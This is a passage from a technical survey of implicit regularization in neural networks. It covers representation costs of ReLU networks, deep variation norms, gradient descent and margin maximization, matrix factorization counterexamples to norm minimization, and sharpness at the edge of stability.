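For a network, the problem runs the other way. The Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives of f in each coordinate, is zero wherever f is linear. At a point x, it adds up the output weights of all neurons whose hyperplanes pass through x. We know these sums for every point and want the weight on each hyperplane. Ongie and colleagues recover the weights by applying a filter that amounts to d − 1 further derivatives and then taking the Radon transform. For smooth functions that decay fast enough, and with one linear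 unit that carries no penalty, the cost is

R(f) = γ ∫ |Radon transform of (−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f|,

where γ = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)) and the integral runs over all directions w and offsets b. For d = 1 this reduces to ∫|f″|. They extend the definition to functions with kinks, for which these derivatives don't exist in the ordinary sense.

The formula contains d + 1 derivatives, where d is the number of inputs, so functions of more inputs must be smoother to have a finite norm. For example, the bump (1 − ‖x‖²)², set to zero outside the unit ball, has a norm of about 46 with three inputs. With five inputs its norm is infinite unless the exponent is raised to at least 3. Shrinking a bump to a tenth of its radius at the same height multiplies its norm by ten. Ongie and colleagues regard this as desirable, since otherwise the fit with the smallest norm could be a set of narrow spikes at the training points.

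Some simple functions also have infinite representation cost. With one input, the triangle max(0, 1 − |x|) has three kinks, with slope changes of 1, 2 and 1, so its cost is 4. With two inputs, no network with one hidden layer can approximate the analogous pyramid, max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), over the whole plane with bounded weights. Each neuron's crease is an infinite line, so the network has to cancel the parts that extend beyond the pyramid's finite creases. For a smooth bump, it can do this by spreading its weights over many lines, but the pyramid's sharp creases prevent this.

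The same holds for almost every piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region. Ongie and colleagues conjectured that a piecewise linear function has finite cost only if a finite network with one hidden layer can compute it exactly. Ongie and Parhi note in *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) that a later theorem confirms the conjecture.

As with the ℓ1 norm in diagonal networks, no fixed kernel's norm ranks functions in the same way, because the square of the penalty is not quadratic in the function. Two ReLU neurons with output weight 1 and different directions each have a penalty of 1, and their sum and their difference each have a penalty of 2. The squared penalties of the sum and the difference add up to 8, whereas under a kernel norm that assigned 1 to each neuron, the corresponding squares would add up to 4.

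### Deeper networks

A network with a second hidden layer can represent the pyramid with small weights. Four neurons in the first layer compute |x₁| and |x₂|, and one neuron in the next layer computes max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|). Balancing the three layers shows that the smallest possible sum of squared weights, divided by the number of layers, is at most about 2.5.

No one has found a formula like the integral of |f″| for deeper ReLU networks, but Ongie and Parhi established several general properties of R(f). To multiply a function by a positive number c, we can multiply the weights in each of the D layers by c^(1/D) and adjust the biases. This multiplies R(f) by c^(2/D). To add two functions, we can run their networks side by side and sum the outputs, so R(f + g) is at most R(f) + R(g).

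A norm has to grow in proportion to c, so we raise R to the power D/2. This gives a quasi-norm, except that it is zero for constant functions. A quasi-norm satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor, here at most 2^(D/2 − 1). The factor is 1 at depth two, where R itself behaves like a norm, and about 1.41 at depth three.

Without the full triangle inequality, the average of two functions can have a larger penalty than either one, as deep linear networks show. A linear network with D layers computes a matrix, and the penalty on that matrix is the sum of its singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions), each raised to the power 2/D. The matrix diag(1, 0) keeps the first input and discards the second, while diag(0, 1) does the opposite. Both have a penalty of 1 at every depth. Their midpoint, diag(½, ½), has a penalty of 2 × (½)^(2/D), which is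 greater than 1 when D > 2.

| Depth | Exponent | Cost of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 1.74 |

The unit ball, the set of matrices with cost at most 1, is convex at depth two, so it contains the midpoint of any two of its members, but it is not convex at greater depths. As depth grows, the cost approaches the rank (the number of non-zero singular values), which can be 2 for the midpoint of two rank-one matrices. Deep networks with small weights therefore favour low-rank matrices.

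Ongie and Parhi proved that the unit ball is also non-convex for ReLU networks deeper than two layers with at least two inputs and two outputs. Their proof uses a lower bound on the cost in terms of the function's derivatives. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values of the derivative matrix throughout some region, the cost is at least 2(σ₁σ₂)^(1/D).

We can apply this bound to the midpoint of the functions (max(0, x₁), 0) and (0, max(0, x₂)) at depth three. Each function needs only a chain of three weights equal to 1, so its sum of squared weights divided by depth is 1. Where both inputs are positive, the midpoint's derivative is diag(½, ½), and the bound gives 1.26, as in the linear case.

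The effect of averaging two equally good fits therefore depends on depth. In the four-point example, any average of the linear spline and min(2x, 3) also fits the data with the smallest possible weights. In deeper networks with several outputs, an average can require larger weights than either function. The theorem doesn't cover networks with a single output, and the effect disappears in linear networks of that kind because they have only one singular value. Ongie and Parhi leave open whether some true norm agrees with their quasi-norm up to constant factors.

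Infinite width isn't needed in practice, because for N training examples, hidden layers of N² neurons are enough to reach the smallest penalized loss over all functions of finite cost. Every function with finite cost at one depth also has finite cost at the next. The pyramid shows that going from depth two to depth three adds new functions, but it is unknown whether each further layer does.

### A true norm for deep networks

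In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) avoid non-convexity by choosing a different measure of a function's size. They start with the set of linear functions with bounded weights and biases. At each further layer, they apply the activation function to members of the previous set, then take all weighted sums of the results in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, together with the limits of such sums. The resulting set is convex at every depth, and a function's norm is the smallest factor by which the set must be scaled to include it.

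For ReLU networks, the variation norm is closely related to the path norm, which is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the absolute weights along each path. Nakhleh and Nowak proved that, once the first layer is suitably normalized, their variation norm is at most the path norm, which is at most the average squared weight norm per layer raised to the power D/2. Functions that a network can represent with small weights therefore have a small variation norm, but a function with a small variation norm can still require large weights.

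The power D/2 matters when we compare networks of different depths. Doubling every weight in a depth-D ReLU network without biases multiplies its squared weight norm by only 4 but its output by 2^D, which is 2,048 at depth 11. A deep network can therefore produce steep functions with moderate weights by multiplying through many layers.

For example, the tent function T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times gives a sawtooth with 512 teeth and slopes of ±1,024. A network of depth 11 can compute this sawtooth by repeating the same layer, and the sum of its squared weights divided by its depth is then at most 35. At depth two, the smallest possible value of the same quantity is about 2.1 million, the total of the sawtooth's absolute slope changes.

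The two figures are on different scales, so the large drop from one to the other doesn't mean that the norm is smaller. Raising 35 to the power 11/2, to make it scale like a norm, gives about 300 million, which is more than the figure at depth two. Nakhleh and Nowak proved that for any ReLU function of one input, extra depth can lower the norm by at most a constant factor, which doesn't depend on the depth. Therefore, a ReLU function with a small norm cannot oscillate rapidly along any straight line through its input space, however deep the network.

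The norm also limits how well networks can fit noise. For N training examples with d inputs, the average correlation with random labels that functions of norm at most 1 can achieve is at most of order √((D + log d)/N), which grows slowly with the depth D. The results carry over to GELU, SiLU and other smooth relatives of the ReLU, whose norms agree with the ReLU norm up to constant factors. For some of these activations, the best known factors grow exponentially with depth, so the norms may differ substantially in deep networks.

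### What depth makes cheaper

With more than one input variable, depth has benefits that rescaling doesn't explain. For example, the pyramid function has a finite variation norm at depth three but an infinite one at depth two. But the infinite norm is for approximating the function over the whole plane, and learning usually requires a good approximation only where the data are.

*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) shows that, even on a bounded set of inputs, approximating a function can require a much larger sum of squared weights with one hidden layer than with two. Each input is a pair of unit vectors u and v in d dimensions, and the target is a sawtooth with 3d cycles applied to √d·⟨u, v⟩. A network with two hidden layers can approximate the inner product in the first and compute the sawtooth in the second, with a sum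 of squared weights of order d^(5/2). A network with one hidden layer needs a sum exponential in d, even for a rough approximation.

The proof of the second claim turns a bound on the norm into a bound on the width. If a network with one hidden layer has cost R, sampling its neurons at random gives a network with about 3R²/ε² neurons that approximates it to within ε. A low-cost approximation of the target would therefore yield a narrow one. But an earlier theorem by Amit Daniely shows that, for functions of this kind, networks with one hidden layer need exponentially many neurons unless their weights are exponentially large.

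Raising d^(5/2) to the power 3/2, to put it on the scale of a norm, still gives a polynomial in d. So multiplication across layers can't explain this gap.

Parkinson and colleagues then showed that the gap affects learning. They consider learners that return a function whose training error and representation cost cannot be lowered without raising the other. With one hidden layer, a learner can fit n training examples exactly with a representation cost only slightly larger than n when d is large. If n is much smaller than the target's exponential representation cost, the learner returns a function with low representation cost that is far from the target. This happens even if someone who knows the true error chooses the trade-off. With two hidden layers, on the order of d¹⁵/ε² examples are enough to reach error ε.

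The exponent 15 is too large for the bound to be useful in practice, and they expect fewer examples to be enough. They also proved that, on the same inputs, if a learner with one hidden layer can learn a family of targets from polynomially many examples, so can a learner with two.

The separation relies on targets that become steeper and oscillate faster as d grows, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open whether it would hold if steepness were limited. Their learners also minimize the norm by definition, and the researchers describe the effect of optimization dynamics on the comparison as a major open question.

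## Does gradient descent on deep networks minimize a norm?

Representation costs describe trained networks only if training finds small weights, and most of the results so far assumed a linear model or an explicit penalty. For nonlinear networks trained without a penalty, whether gradient descent minimizes a norm depends on the loss. With the logistic loss, the weights grow without limit, and their direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin. With the squared loss, gradient descent can fail to minimize a norm even for a single ReLU neuron.

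### Margins in the weights

Multiplying all the weights of a homogeneous network by c multiplies its output by c^D. In a ReLU network without biases, the degree D is the number of layers. The network stays homogeneous if the first layer has biases, but later biases and skip connections usually make it non-homogeneous because they add signals that scale with different powers of c. The normalized margin of a homogeneous network is its smallest training score divided by ‖θ‖^D, so scaling up the weights alone cannot increase it.

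Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied what happens once training has classified every example correctly. For the exponential loss L = Σ exp(−score), their analysis starts when L falls below 1. From then on they follow a smoothed margin,

log(1/L)/‖θ‖^D.

For n examples, this is below the normalized margin by at most log(n)/‖θ‖^D, a gap that vanishes as the weights grow.

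Under gradient flow, the smoothed margin, which is log(1/L) divided by the length of the weights to the power D, never decreases. The movement of the weights has a part that changes their length and a part that turns them. Gradient flow never shortens the weights in this phase, because every score is positive. Lengthening them by a factor c > 1 multiplies every score by c^D, which multiplies log(1/L) by at least c^D, so the smoothed margin cannot fall. Turning the weights lowers the loss at a fixed length, so the smoothed margin rises.

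The smoothed margin is also bounded above, so the weights cannot keep turning by a fixed amount each time their length doubles. Whenever they have almost stopped turning, the loss gradient is almost parallel to the weights. That gradient is a sum of the gradients of the scores, weighted by exp(−score), so the examples with the smallest scores dominate it. Together, these two properties are approximately the KKT conditions for minimizing ½‖θ‖² while keeping every score at 1 or more, which is equivalent to maximizing the normalized margin. Lyu and Li proved that every limit point of the weights' direction is the direction of a KKT point. They also proved a version for gradient descent with finite steps, but it requires smooth networks, which excludes ReLU.

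Their theorem does not establish whether the direction of the parameters, θ/‖θ‖, converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which it circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. They used the fact that the functions these layers compute cannot oscillate infinitely often to prove that the path of θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. The direction therefore converges, and so does the normalized score of every training example. In their experiments, the scores also settled in a DenseNet, an image classifier that the theorem does not cover because it has skip connections and biases.

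For smooth networks, Lyu and Li showed that the weights at the limit are also the hard-margin SVM solution for the tangent kernel evaluated at the limiting direction. Training produces this kernel, whereas the relevant kernel in the kernel regime is the one at the start of training, so the result doesn't tell us in advance which function the network will learn.

As in linear classification, convergence is slow, so an ordinary training run ends long before the margin stops rising. The weight norm grows like (log t)^(1/D). When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with a constant step size, the normalized margin had reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs and was still rising. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of epochs, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

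### Why a KKT point may not be optimal

For linear classifiers, the maximum-margin problem is convex, so a KKT point is the solution. In a deep network, the scores involve products of weights, so the problem is not convex and a KKT point may not even be a local optimum.

Safran, Vardi and Lee give a small example in *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*. The training inputs are 4 and −4, both labeled +1, and the network has two hidden neurons. The first starts with incoming weight 0, bias 1 and output weight 1, and all the weights of the second start at zero, so the network initially outputs 1 everywhere. The two examples' gradients for the first neuron's incoming weight cancel, so that weight stays at zero. The second neuron's weights also stay at zero, because the gradient for each contains another of them as a factor. Training therefore only increases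 the constant that the network outputs.

At a score of 1, this solution has a squared weight norm of 2. The function |x|/4 also gives both examples a score of 1, and two neurons with weights of ±½ and no biases compute it with a squared norm of 1. Gradient flow therefore ends with half the normalized margin of |x|/4. The initialization is contrived, and the lost margin is harmless here because both functions label every nonzero input +1. But the example rules out any general theorem that gradient flow finds the largest margin, along with generalization bounds that assume it does.

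### A true maximum margin at infinite width

The second neuron in that example could not grow, so the network could not use it. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by using infinitely many hidden neurons whose starting weights point in every direction. They prove that gradient flow then reaches a classifier with the largest margin among functions of a given variation norm. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, this norm equals the representation cost with penalized biases, up to a constant factor.

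Width helps for two reasons. First, the network's output is an average over neurons, so it is linear in the distribution of neurons. Maximizing the margin over such distributions is therefore a convex problem, even though training the individual weights is not. Second, each neuron contributes a function of degree 2 in its own weights, so its length grows at a rate proportional to its current length times the amount by which its direction would improve the smoothed margin. Neurons pointing in the most useful directions grow exponentially faster than the rest, and a wide network has such neurons because some neuron starts near every direction.

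The theorem has strong assumptions. The neurons' outputs must be differentiable in the weights, which allows squared ReLUs but not ordinary ones. Chizat and Bach also assume that the distribution of directions and the relative influence of the examples on the gradient both converge. They prove a partial result for ReLU under a further condition that they say is arguably too strong. The theorem gives no bound on how many neurons or steps training needs.

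Training both layers can do much better than a kernel method when the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. Chizat and Bach's error bound contains the ratio of the data's radius to the distance between the classes, raised to a power of roughly (r + 3)/2, where r is the number of relevant directions. Training only the output layer gives a kernel SVM, and the bound then uses the full input dimension d instead of r. With r = 2 and d = 15, the powers are about 2.5 and 9. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the kernel method is worse, but training both layers gave lower test error in simulations with 1,000 ReLU neurons.

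In one of these simulations, which started from very large weights, the classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for the initial tangent kernel and only later the one for the variation norm. The diagonal networks behaved similarly in classification.

### Other optimizers and reused weights

Changing the optimizer changes the norm. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended the results for linear models to smooth homogeneous networks. Adam without its stability constant converges to a KKT point of the margin problem that measures the weights by their largest absolute value. Muon is a newer optimizer that sets all singular values of each layer's averaged gradient to 1 before taking a step. Its margin problem measures the weights by the largest spectral norm of any layer.

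These norms can favour quite different functions. When the input (1, 2) had label +1, gradient descent took the two-layer diagonal network to the sparse direction (0, 1). If instead no weight may exceed m in absolute value, the largest possible score is m² + 2m², which requires all weights to equal m and gives the non-sparse direction (1, 1).

Something similar happens with Muon when a linear model's coefficient matrix is a product of two weight matrices. Minimizing the Euclidean norm of the weights favours a low-rank product, but minimizing their spectral norm penalizes only the product's largest singular value, so the others can grow to match it without increasing the spectral norm.

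Gronich and Vardi assume that the direction of the weights converges with a positive margin, whereas Ji and Telgarsky proved convergence for gradient flow. Gronich and Vardi also require step sizes that shrink over time, and the schedule 1/t qualifies for any degree above 1. In their experiments, the margin that training maximized did depend on the optimizer.

Another extension drops the assumption that all scores grow at the same rate. A linear state space model reads a sequence one token at a time, updates a hidden state by h ← Ah + Bx, and outputs Ch at the end. The first token of a sequence of length l contributes CA^(l−1)Bx to the output, so the degree in the weights grows with l. If A, B and C are single numbers that all equal 3, the output is 9 for the sequence (1) and 81 for the sequence (1, 0, 0). With label +1 and the exponential loss, the factor exp(−score) is about 10³¹ times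 larger for the short sequence.

*Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training* (Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi, 2026) proves that the limit direction is a KKT point of a modified margin problem. In this problem, only the examples whose scores grow most slowly have to reach a margin of 1, and the others impose weaker feasibility constraints. An example's effective degree measures how fast its score grows, and it can be lower than the degree of the polynomial. For instance, w₁ + (w₂ − w₃)² has degree 2, but it grows only linearly if the three weights stay equal. When longer sequences have a higher effective degree, the short ones determine the classifier. The theorem assumes that the loss reaches zero, that the direction converges and that every example has a well-defined effective degree.

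### One ReLU neuron with the squared loss

With numerical targets, the weights usually converge to a finite point, which can depend on the path they took during training. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, studied a single neuron σ(⟨w, x⟩), the smallest possible case, trained by gradient flow from w = 0. If the activation σ is strictly increasing, as a leaky ReLU is, fitting a target y means setting ⟨w, x⟩ to σ⁻¹(y). The argument for linear regression then applies, so training finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm.

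For a ReLU this fails on three examples:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

When γ is positive, the perfect fits are the weights (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 1, and s = 0 gives the smallest norm. Early in training the second weight rises above zero, so the prediction on the third example is positive. That example's target is zero, so the gradient pushes the third weight down. Later the second weight falls towards −1 and the neuron switches off on the third example, so the third weight stops changing. It ends at about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

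If some function R of the weights explained these choices, gradient flow would always end at a perfect fit with the smallest R. The perfect fits are the same for all three values of γ, so R would have to be equal at all three endpoints. Rotating the inputs rotates the whole path, and multiplying the targets by a positive number rescales it, so similar equalities would hold everywhere in weight space. Vardi and Shamir chained these equalities together to prove that R must be constant on all nonzero weights, which means it cannot distinguish one nonzero perfect fit from another. A function that also depends on the data could work, but one that equals 0 at the endpoint and 1 everywhere else does so only trivially.

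The theorem rules out an exact description but not a good approximation. In the example, the endpoint for γ = 5 is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest solution. More generally, when gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, the final weights are at most twice as long as w*, the perfect fit of smallest norm. Because the ReLU never decreases, ⟨w, x⟩ is above ⟨w*, x⟩ when a prediction is too high and below it when a prediction is too low, so no example's gradient moves w away from w*. The distance to w* starts at ‖w*‖ and cannot grow, so the final length is at most 2‖w*‖. For a single neuron, this is enough for standard generalization bounds.

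Adding a trainable output weight v changes little. Gradient flow conserves ‖w‖² − v², so training that starts near zero keeps the layers balanced, with ‖w‖ ≈ |v|. Vardi and Shamir showed that R can capture only this balance, since it must be constant on all nonzero balanced parameter settings. Their result depends on an assumption about two of the training paths, which they supported with simulations but did not prove.

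Three hand-picked examples may not represent typical data. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, analysed random high-dimensional inputs, which are nearly perpendicular. Earlier work had shown that gradient flow finds the minimum-norm solution when the inputs are exactly perpendicular. For nearly perpendicular inputs and networks of one or two neurons, Lai and colleagues proved that gradient descent with small finite steps ends within a distance of order √(n/‖λ‖₁) of that solution, where n is the number of examples and ‖λ‖₁ is the total variance of the features. With 100 examples and a million uncorrelated features of variance 1, this is about 0.01. They also proved a lower bound of the same order, so the two solutions are close but distinct.

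However, the minimum-norm solution is also short in high dimensions. With d such features, each input has length about √d, so a single neuron needs weights of length only about √(n/d) to fit n positive targets of size 1. If a fixed share of the targets is positive, the gap and the solution shrink at the same rate as d grows. The theorem shows that the solutions are close in absolute distance, but the gap doesn't become negligible relative to their length. The theorem also requires d to be larger than a constant times n², so 1,000 examples need at least on the order of a million features.

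### Matrix factorization

Networks with several outputs provide a sharper counterexample, even when they are linear. In matrix completion, we observe some entries of an unknown matrix and want to predict the others. In matrix factorization, we write the estimate as W = W₂W₁, which is a two-layer linear network, and train both factors by gradient descent on the squared error over the observed entries. If the inner dimension is large enough, W can be any matrix, so the loss does not determine the missing entries.

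In practice, gradient descent with small steps and a start near zero tends to find low-rank matrices. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that it finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Because the nuclear norm is the representation cost of a two-layer linear network, the conjecture means that training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Arora and colleagues later found that deeper factorizations recovered low-rank matrices more accurately, and conjectured that no norm or quasi-norm could explain the results.

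*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) addresses this question with a 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are observed to be 1 and whose bottom-right entry is observed to be 0. Only the top-left entry, w, is free, so every exact fit has determinant w·0 − 1·1 = −1.

Suppose that the layers start balanced and the product W₂W₁ starts with a positive determinant. The singular values of W₂W₁ can then approach zero but never reach it, just as the product uv cannot cross zero in the balanced model discussed earlier. The determinant therefore stays positive, so training can never reach an exact fit, though it can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. If the off-diagonal entries are near 1 and the bottom-right entry is a small number s, a positive determinant requires w·s to be greater than about 1, so |w| must be greater than about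 1/|s|. As the loss approaches zero, s shrinks toward zero and |w| must grow without bound.

The table shows how a large free entry affects an exact fit, and roughly how low the training loss can get before the entry must be that large.

| Free entry | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.099 | 10.2 | 1.06 | 0.005 |
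| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 | 0.00005 |

Effective rank is a continuous version of rank, computed from the entropy of the singular values after they are normalized to sum to 1. Training drives the effective rank of W towards 1 while every norm of W goes to infinity. If the entries of W were trained directly, the free entry would have no gradient and would keep its starting value, so the effect comes entirely from the parametrization.

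The determinant starts positive with probability one half for the usual random starts, because reversing the signs of one row reverses the determinant's sign. Starting closer to zero doesn't change this probability, since rescaling leaves the sign unchanged. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero for two layers when W starts as a small positive multiple of the identity matrix, and observed the same for other starts and depths.

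Changing the observed 0 to 0.01 addresses the objection that the 2017 conjecture applied only when training converges to a finite matrix. An exact fit then has determinant 0.01w − 1, so if the determinant stays positive during training, the run can only converge to a fit with w of at least 100. Such a fit has a nuclear norm of at least 100, whereas the smallest possible for an exact fit is 2.

### Do quasi-norms rescue the idea?

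The quasi-norm penalties of deeper linear networks do not fit the example better than the nuclear norm does, even though they favour low rank more strongly. In the original problem, an exact fit has singular values σ and 1/σ, because the absolute value of its determinant is 1. The sum of their p-th powers, σ^p + σ^(−p), is smallest when σ = 1, which happens only when w = 0. This holds for every positive p, including p = 2/D for a factorization with D layers. The fit with the smallest weights therefore has w = 0 at every depth, and training from a positive determinant moves away from it.

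A small p makes the penalty grow very slowly with the free entry. With p = 0.1, the sum rises only from 2 to 2.2 as the free entry goes from 0 to 100. But it still rises, and Razin and Cohen proved that every quasi-norm goes to infinity as the free entry does. Their proof doesn't apply to rank, which isn't a quasi-norm because multiplying a matrix by a nonzero number doesn't change its rank.

Razin and Cohen suggest that implicit bias in matrix factorization is better understood as a search for low rank. The 2 × 2 example is stronger evidence against norm minimization than for this proposal, because any method that lowered the loss while keeping the determinant positive would end up near a rank-one matrix, whether or not it generally favored low rank. Better support comes from experiments in which gradient descent recovers larger low-rank matrices. Razin and Cohen also found a similar tendency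 in tensor factorization, which replaces matrices with arrays of more dimensions and corresponds to a certain kind of nonlinear network.

### Counting linear pieces

Some results describe the learned function without claiming that its norm is minimal. Safran and colleagues proved such a result for classification by ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and biases. If the labels switch sign at most r times along the line, then once the average training loss is below 1/n, gradient flow converges in direction to a network with at most 32r + 67 linear pieces, regardless of its width and starting weights. For r = 3 the bound is 163, whereas a network with 10,000 hidden neurons can have 10,001 pieces. The constants are larger than necessary because they preferred a simple proof to a tight bound.

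The proof uses only the KKT conditions, so it also applies when the margin is not the largest possible. In the example with inputs 4 and −4, the learned function has one linear piece, while the alternative with the larger margin has two.

At a KKT point, a hidden neuron's incoming weight and bias are its output weight times two sums over the examples on which it is active. Its kink is at minus the bias divided by the incoming weight, so the output weight cancels. With one-dimensional inputs, a right-facing neuron is active on all the examples to the right of its kink. Any two right-facing neurons with kinks in the same gap between neighbouring examples are therefore active on the same examples, so their kinks coincide. The same holds for left-facing neurons. The number of examples therefore limits the number of kinks, however wide the network is. A closer analysis of the sums shows that each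 run of examples with the same label contains at most a constant number of kinks, which gives a bound in terms of r.

A function with few linear pieces can switch sign only a few times, so the result implies a generalization bound. On the order of r·log(1/ε)/ε examples are enough to reach test error ε with high probability, regardless of the network's width. Minimizing the weight norm without penalizing biases would not guarantee this bound, because some minimum-norm functions have infinitely many pieces.

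Safran and colleagues also proved that training reaches the required loss, but only for wide networks with unusually large starting weights in the hidden layer. For inputs between −1 and 1, three label switches and a failure probability of 10%, their condition requires at least 89,000 hidden neurons. The argument about kinks depends on the order of points on a line. With d input dimensions, the number of ways a hyperplane can separate n points is on the order of n^d, so the same reasoning gives a much weaker bound.

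## Is flatness a property of the weights or of the function?

Most of the results so far describe gradient flow or very small steps. Larger steps rule out some solutions, because gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum where the loss curves too sharply for its step size. The sharpness of a weight setting is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian there, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and a minimum is called flat when its sharpness is low.

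### The stability condition

Near a minimum, the loss along an eigenvector of the Hessian is roughly its lowest value plus ½κz², where κ is the eigenvalue and z is the displacement from the minimum. The gradient is κz, so one step of gradient descent with step size η changes z to (1 − ηκ)z. This shrinks z if ηκ is below 2, but if ηκ is above 2, the weights jump across the minimum and land farther away. In this approximation the eigenvectors don't affect each other, so the minimum is stable only if the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, is at most 2/η. For an eigenvalue of 20, a step size of 0.09 multiplies z by −0.8 and training converges, while a step size of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2 and training diverges.

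If the two-weight network f(x) = vwx is trained on a single example, x = 1 with target a, the loss is ½(vw − a)², and every point on the curve vw = a is a minimum. At these minima, the Hessian has diagonal entries w² and v² and off-diagonal entries vw. Its eigenvalues are 0 along the curve and v² + w² across it. For a = 1, the sharpness is 2 at (v, w) = (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is stable only up to a sharpness of 2/0.1 = 20, so it can settle at the first point but not at the second.

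### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) showed in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that full-batch training routinely reaches this limit. In their experiments, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value while the loss continued to fall unevenly. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately began rising again until it reached the new limit. Under gradient flow, the sharpness of one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 climbed from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a step size under about 0.0009 to stay below the limit along that entire path.

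The two-weight network shows why training need not diverge at the limit. Gradient flow, which conserves v² − w², can end at a very sharp minimum. Finite steps shrink this difference, and they do so faster when the errors are larger. If the weights approach a minimum that is too sharp, they start jumping across it, the errors grow, and the difference shrinks. The sharpness at a minimum is √((v² − w²)² + 4a²), so it falls as the difference shrinks. The weights therefore drift along the curve towards flatter minima until the jumps die out, provided the jumps don't become too large first. In larger networks, the third derivatives of the loss produce a similar drift, which researchers call self-stabilization.

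*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) averages over these oscillations. The result, the central flow, is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. It predicts long training runs accurately in small networks, but becomes less accurate at large step sizes and may not work well with ReLU. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives the central flow for losses with a steep valley and a gently sloping floor. The derivation is a formal calculation, not a proof, and the paper gives artificial examples where the prediction fails.

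Other models also describe the oscillations. *Rod Flow* (2026) closely tracks gradient descent on a two-weight loss where the weights oscillate until the sharpness has fallen to 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the initial overshoot of the sharpness, which the central flow leaves out.

If this picture is right, large-step training approximately minimizes the loss subject to a limit on sharpness. Cohen and colleagues state that they are not claiming sharpness is connected to generalization. Such a connection requires that limiting the sharpness of the weights also limits which functions they can compute.

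### The rescaling objection

In the two-weight network with a = 1, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, f(x) = x, but the second is fifty times sharper. At (1000, 0.001) the sharpness is a million. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved that the same thing happens in ReLU networks in general. Multiplying one layer's weights by c and dividing another's by c doesn't change the function, but it multiplies some entries of the Hessian by c² and divides others by c². Every minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has equivalent weights with arbitrarily high sharpness. So if one minimum generalizes better than another, there is a third that generalizes as well as the better one and is sharper than both.

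Other definitions of flatness don't escape the objection. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is at least as large as the biggest one, so rescaling can inflate it too. In a deep network, rescaling can inflate many eigenvalues at once. A different measure takes the highest loss within a distance ε of the minimum. By shrinking the first layer and enlarging the second, we can bring the weights within ε of a setting where the first layer is zero and the network outputs a constant. The highest loss nearby is then at least the loss of that constant, even though the function at the minimum hasn't changed. (The volume of the surrounding low-loss region is infinite for every non-constant ReLU minimum, so it cannot rank them either.)

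Changing the coordinates can also change the sharpness without changing the function, even when the weights have no redundancy. The loss ½(b − 1)² has sharpness 1. If we write b = 10u and train u, the sharpness is 100, and if we write b = u/10, it is 0.01. Dinh and colleagues accepted that the flatter minima found in practice tended to generalize better, but they concluded that flatness cannot explain this unless one first specifies the parametrization.

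### The flattest weights for a function

Rescaling the layers can make a minimum as sharp as we like, but it cannot make it as flat as we like. In the two-weight network,

v² + w² ≥ 2|vw| = 2|a|,

with equality when |v| = |w|. A stable minimum needs v² + w² to be at most 2/η, so it can exist only if |a| ≤ 1/η. With a step size of 0.1, no function with a slope above 10 has a stable implementation, whichever weights we choose.

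For the earlier neuron that computes 6x for positive x, the lowest possible sharpness on the example x = 1 with target 6 is 12, so gradient descent with a step size above 1/6 is unstable at all weights that compute this function. Minimizing over all the weights that compute a function removes the ambiguity Dinh and colleagues found, much as it did for the representation cost. The minimum still depends on the architecture and on the data in the loss, but not on which of the equivalent weights training reaches.

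Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, proved a version for deep linear networks. With the factor ½ in the loss, as above, the sharpness of a network with D layers that computes the best coefficients b is at least

D·s·‖b‖^(2 − 2/D),

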